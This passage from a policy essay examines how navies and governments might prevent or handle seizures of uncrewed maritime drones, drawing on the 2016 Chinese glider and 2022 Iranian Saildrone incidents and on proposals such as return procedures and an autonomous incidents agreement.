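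Transponders compromise secrecy more, because a signal that identifies a drone to a coastguard also shows a captor where it is. The tracking signals ships use now can also be forged. The IMO has approved a more secure system that can authenticate messages, and expects that the rules allowing ships to use it will enter into force in January 2028. Neither system helps while a glider is underwater.

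A compromise would be a beacon that switches on only when the craft breaks down or somebody lifts it out of the water. Shugart similarly suggests that navies agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed craft is no longer under effective control. Craft on the surface could use the breakdown signals in the Code for Unplanned Encounters, which are two black balls by day and two red lights, one above the other, by night. In August 2022 Iran said that a Saildrone had drifted after losing contact with its operators. If Saildrones were known to show red lights automatically after losing contact, the absence of lights would have been evidence against Iran's account. But a thief could also see from the lights that the boat was helpless, so a navy might want to disable them near a hostile coast.

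### A procedure for giving craft back

States could agree on a procedure for uncrewed craft that drift, fail or get taken. A ship that found one would first try to contact the owner. It could move a craft that endangered shipping, but would leave the casing closed, report what it had done and return the craft within, say, 72 hours. Both sides would sign a list of the equipment on board.

A 1968 space treaty could serve as a model. A state that finds another state's fallen satellite, or part of one, must notify the owner and return the object if asked, even if the finder objects to what the satellite was doing. The owner must supply identifying data on request before the return, and pays the costs.

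Such a procedure would have made the most difference in 2016. China kept the glider for five days, and a three-day deadline would have given its experts less time to study it. The ban on opening the casing would have mattered more, but the Chinese navy had a strong motive to break it, as a retired Chinese admiral publicly described the value of the recorded data. The United States could not have proved that the navy had copied anything. A seal that shows whether someone has opened the casing would help a little.

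A signed list would have shown whether the cameras were on the Saildrones when the *Jamaran* handed them over in the Red Sea in 2022. The Iranian crew might have refused to sign, but a refusal would also have been informative. The procedure would have changed almost nothing in the Gulf, because the Iranians released the Saildrone within about four hours.

The main political objection is that a government would be promising to return machines that spy on it. China would be reluctant to protect American gliders near its submarine bases, and the United States might be equally reluctant to protect a Chinese glider off Guam. The procedure would be easier to accept if it applied only beyond the territorial sea and stated that returning a craft did not concede its immunity. Such a statement would also let the procedure cover gliders whether or not they are legally ships. China and the United States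 took a similar approach in 2014, when they agreed on rules of conduct without settling the legal questions.

A guaranteed return could make owners less careful about where their craft stray. Charging the owner for recovery, as the 1968 treaty does, would not deter a rich navy, but the parties could suspend the guarantee for an owner whose craft kept turning up in the same sensitive place.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

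Horowitz and Scharre's best-known proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet other states' forces. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think it should be in writing so that states know what to expect.

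Navies cannot verify each other's software, but Horowitz and Scharre argue that navies can still observe how a craft behaves. If a rule required drones to stay at least 500 metres from foreign warships, a captain could measure the distance.

This works well for routine encounters but badly for rare ones. A boat might keep its distance a thousand times and still have an instruction to open fire if someone attaches a towline. The other side would see the boat follow that instruction only during the incident the agreement was meant to prevent. CNAS's 2024 study therefore advises governments to focus on what outsiders can check, such as position, lights, markings and visible weapons.

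One possible rule is that an autonomous craft may fire only if someone fires at it first. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that the result could be stable if every navy followed this rule. To cover seizures, the rule would also need a provision that lifting, towing or boarding an uncrewed craft never allows it to fire, because the parties might otherwise disagree about whether a grappling hook counts as an attack.

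The proposed agreement would have done little in 2016 or 2022. Those disputes were about how crewed ships treated unarmed drones, and no known facts suggest that the drones' software provoked them. A hotline might have brought the glider back somewhat sooner in 2016, though the two governments reached a deal within two days anyway. The agreement would be more useful for armed boats in a carrier group, which may meet foreign ships when no operator is in contact with them.

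Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking craft to show how autonomous they are, but they note that the mark would be hard to verify and that a misunderstood one could be more dangerous than none. A patrol crew probably needs to know who owns a boat and whether it is armed more than how autonomous it is.

They also mention keeping autonomous craft out of sensitive areas, possibly including other countries' EEZs. A ban on all uncrewed craft in foreign EEZs would have prevented every American loss in 2016 and 2022. The glider was in the Philippine zone, and the Gulf and the Red Sea are too narrow to contain any high seas if the coastal states claim their full zones. But the ban would have prevented these losses by ending the patrols. The United States insists on its right to conduct military surveys in foreign EEZs and would be unlikely to give that up to protect some inexpensive drones. Shugart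 proposes a temporary ban on armed drones during a crisis, which would require much smaller concessions.

Governments have not adopted the agreement. In 2026 Horowitz, who had since worked on new military technology at the Pentagon, still described it as a possibility. He also noted that disclosure could reveal a navy's capabilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. Little work has gone into the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study the idea and a workshop that followed. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

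In a 2024 study quoted by Breaking Defense, Shugart wrote that negotiating with China would be "a tough slog". According to CNAS, China tends to think verification favours the stronger side, and wants trust to come before inspections. But there is some interest in China. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement.

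An agreement on drones might make shooting less likely even if it didn't stop seizures. China and India had promised restraint along their border, yet their soldiers fought deadly clashes there in 2020. They mostly used fists and clubs, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept them from using guns.

### Declaring status in advance

A government can announce how it will treat uncrewed craft without waiting for a treaty. Shugart recommends that the United States start by declaring that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 memorandums and the Code for Unplanned Encounters to all uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Allies could join the declaration. The United States could then ask China for small amendments to the same effect, and later for fuller rules, including radio frequencies for contacting drones and a ban on blinding their sensors or disrupting their control links.

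The United States claims in its 2022 naval handbook that its own uncrewed systems are immune, but the declaration Shugart wants would also promise restraint towards other countries' craft. Washington could make that promise more persuasive by stating that it will return, unopened, any Chinese glider found outside American territorial waters if China does the same for American gliders.

If the United States had made a declaration of this kind before December 2016, Chinese officials could not have relied so easily on the lack of agreed rules, and they would have risked losing gliders of their own. The declaration might not have changed the outcome, because they never argued publicly that gliders lack immunity. Shugart also warns that China may distrust rules that the United States announces first. Iran would have had less to gain from an American promise, unless its navy had its own drones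 that it wanted back.

### What one navy can do alone

The most reliable measures don't require a rival's cooperation. A navy can leave secret equipment off any craft it sends where others may seize it, encrypt the recorded data and store as little as possible. By its own account, the United States kept sensitive technology off its Saildrones, which limited the harm when their cameras went missing. These precautions make the craft less capable, and even ordinary instruments can collect data that a navy would not want to lose.

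Designing craft to be expendable reduces the pressure to fight for them. But if a navy never reacts, a state that seizes its craft faces few consequences. Baker assumes that a state that can absorb the consequences of hostile acts short of war will probably continue them while they bring an advantage. A protest, a bill for missing parts and prompt publication of the evidence would impose some consequences at little risk. The navy should also avoid calling a craft worthless in public, since it may later want compensation.

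Keeping a crewed ship nearby has had mixed results. The unarmed *Bowditch* could not stop the seizure in 2016. American warships were close during both of Iran's seizures in 2022, but Iran released the drones within hours in the Gulf and only the next day in the Red Sea. These few cases suggest that an armed escort may shorten a seizure but doesn't reliably prevent one. An escort also puts sailors back into the confrontation and occupies ships that drones were supposed to free. A navy with a hundred drones might keep one ship within a few hours' reach of each group and accept that it will sometimes arrive late.

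Both of Iran's explanations in 2022 relied on the safety of shipping, and an owner can prepare for that complaint. According to Fletcher and colleagues, immune vessels need not follow designated sea lanes but may do so voluntarily. A navy could announce that its slow drones will stay a fixed distance from traffic lanes and warn mariners about the general area where they work. The US Navy disclosed its Red Sea drones' distance from the traffic lanes only after Iran had taken them. An earlier notice would have revealed little, since the drones had worked there for months, and would have made Iran's account harder to believe.

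Finally, a government can decide before an incident who may order force to recover a drone. The captain on the scene should keep the authority to protect his crew. But it would be safer to require an order from a fleet commander or the capital before using force to recover an empty boat under tow, because a drone is rarely worth a life and the captor may soon return it. The navy could lose the drone while waiting for the order. If the rule were published, a captor could also estimate how long he had before the navy could act, so a navy might reasonably keep the details secret while making clear that it will always demand the craft back.
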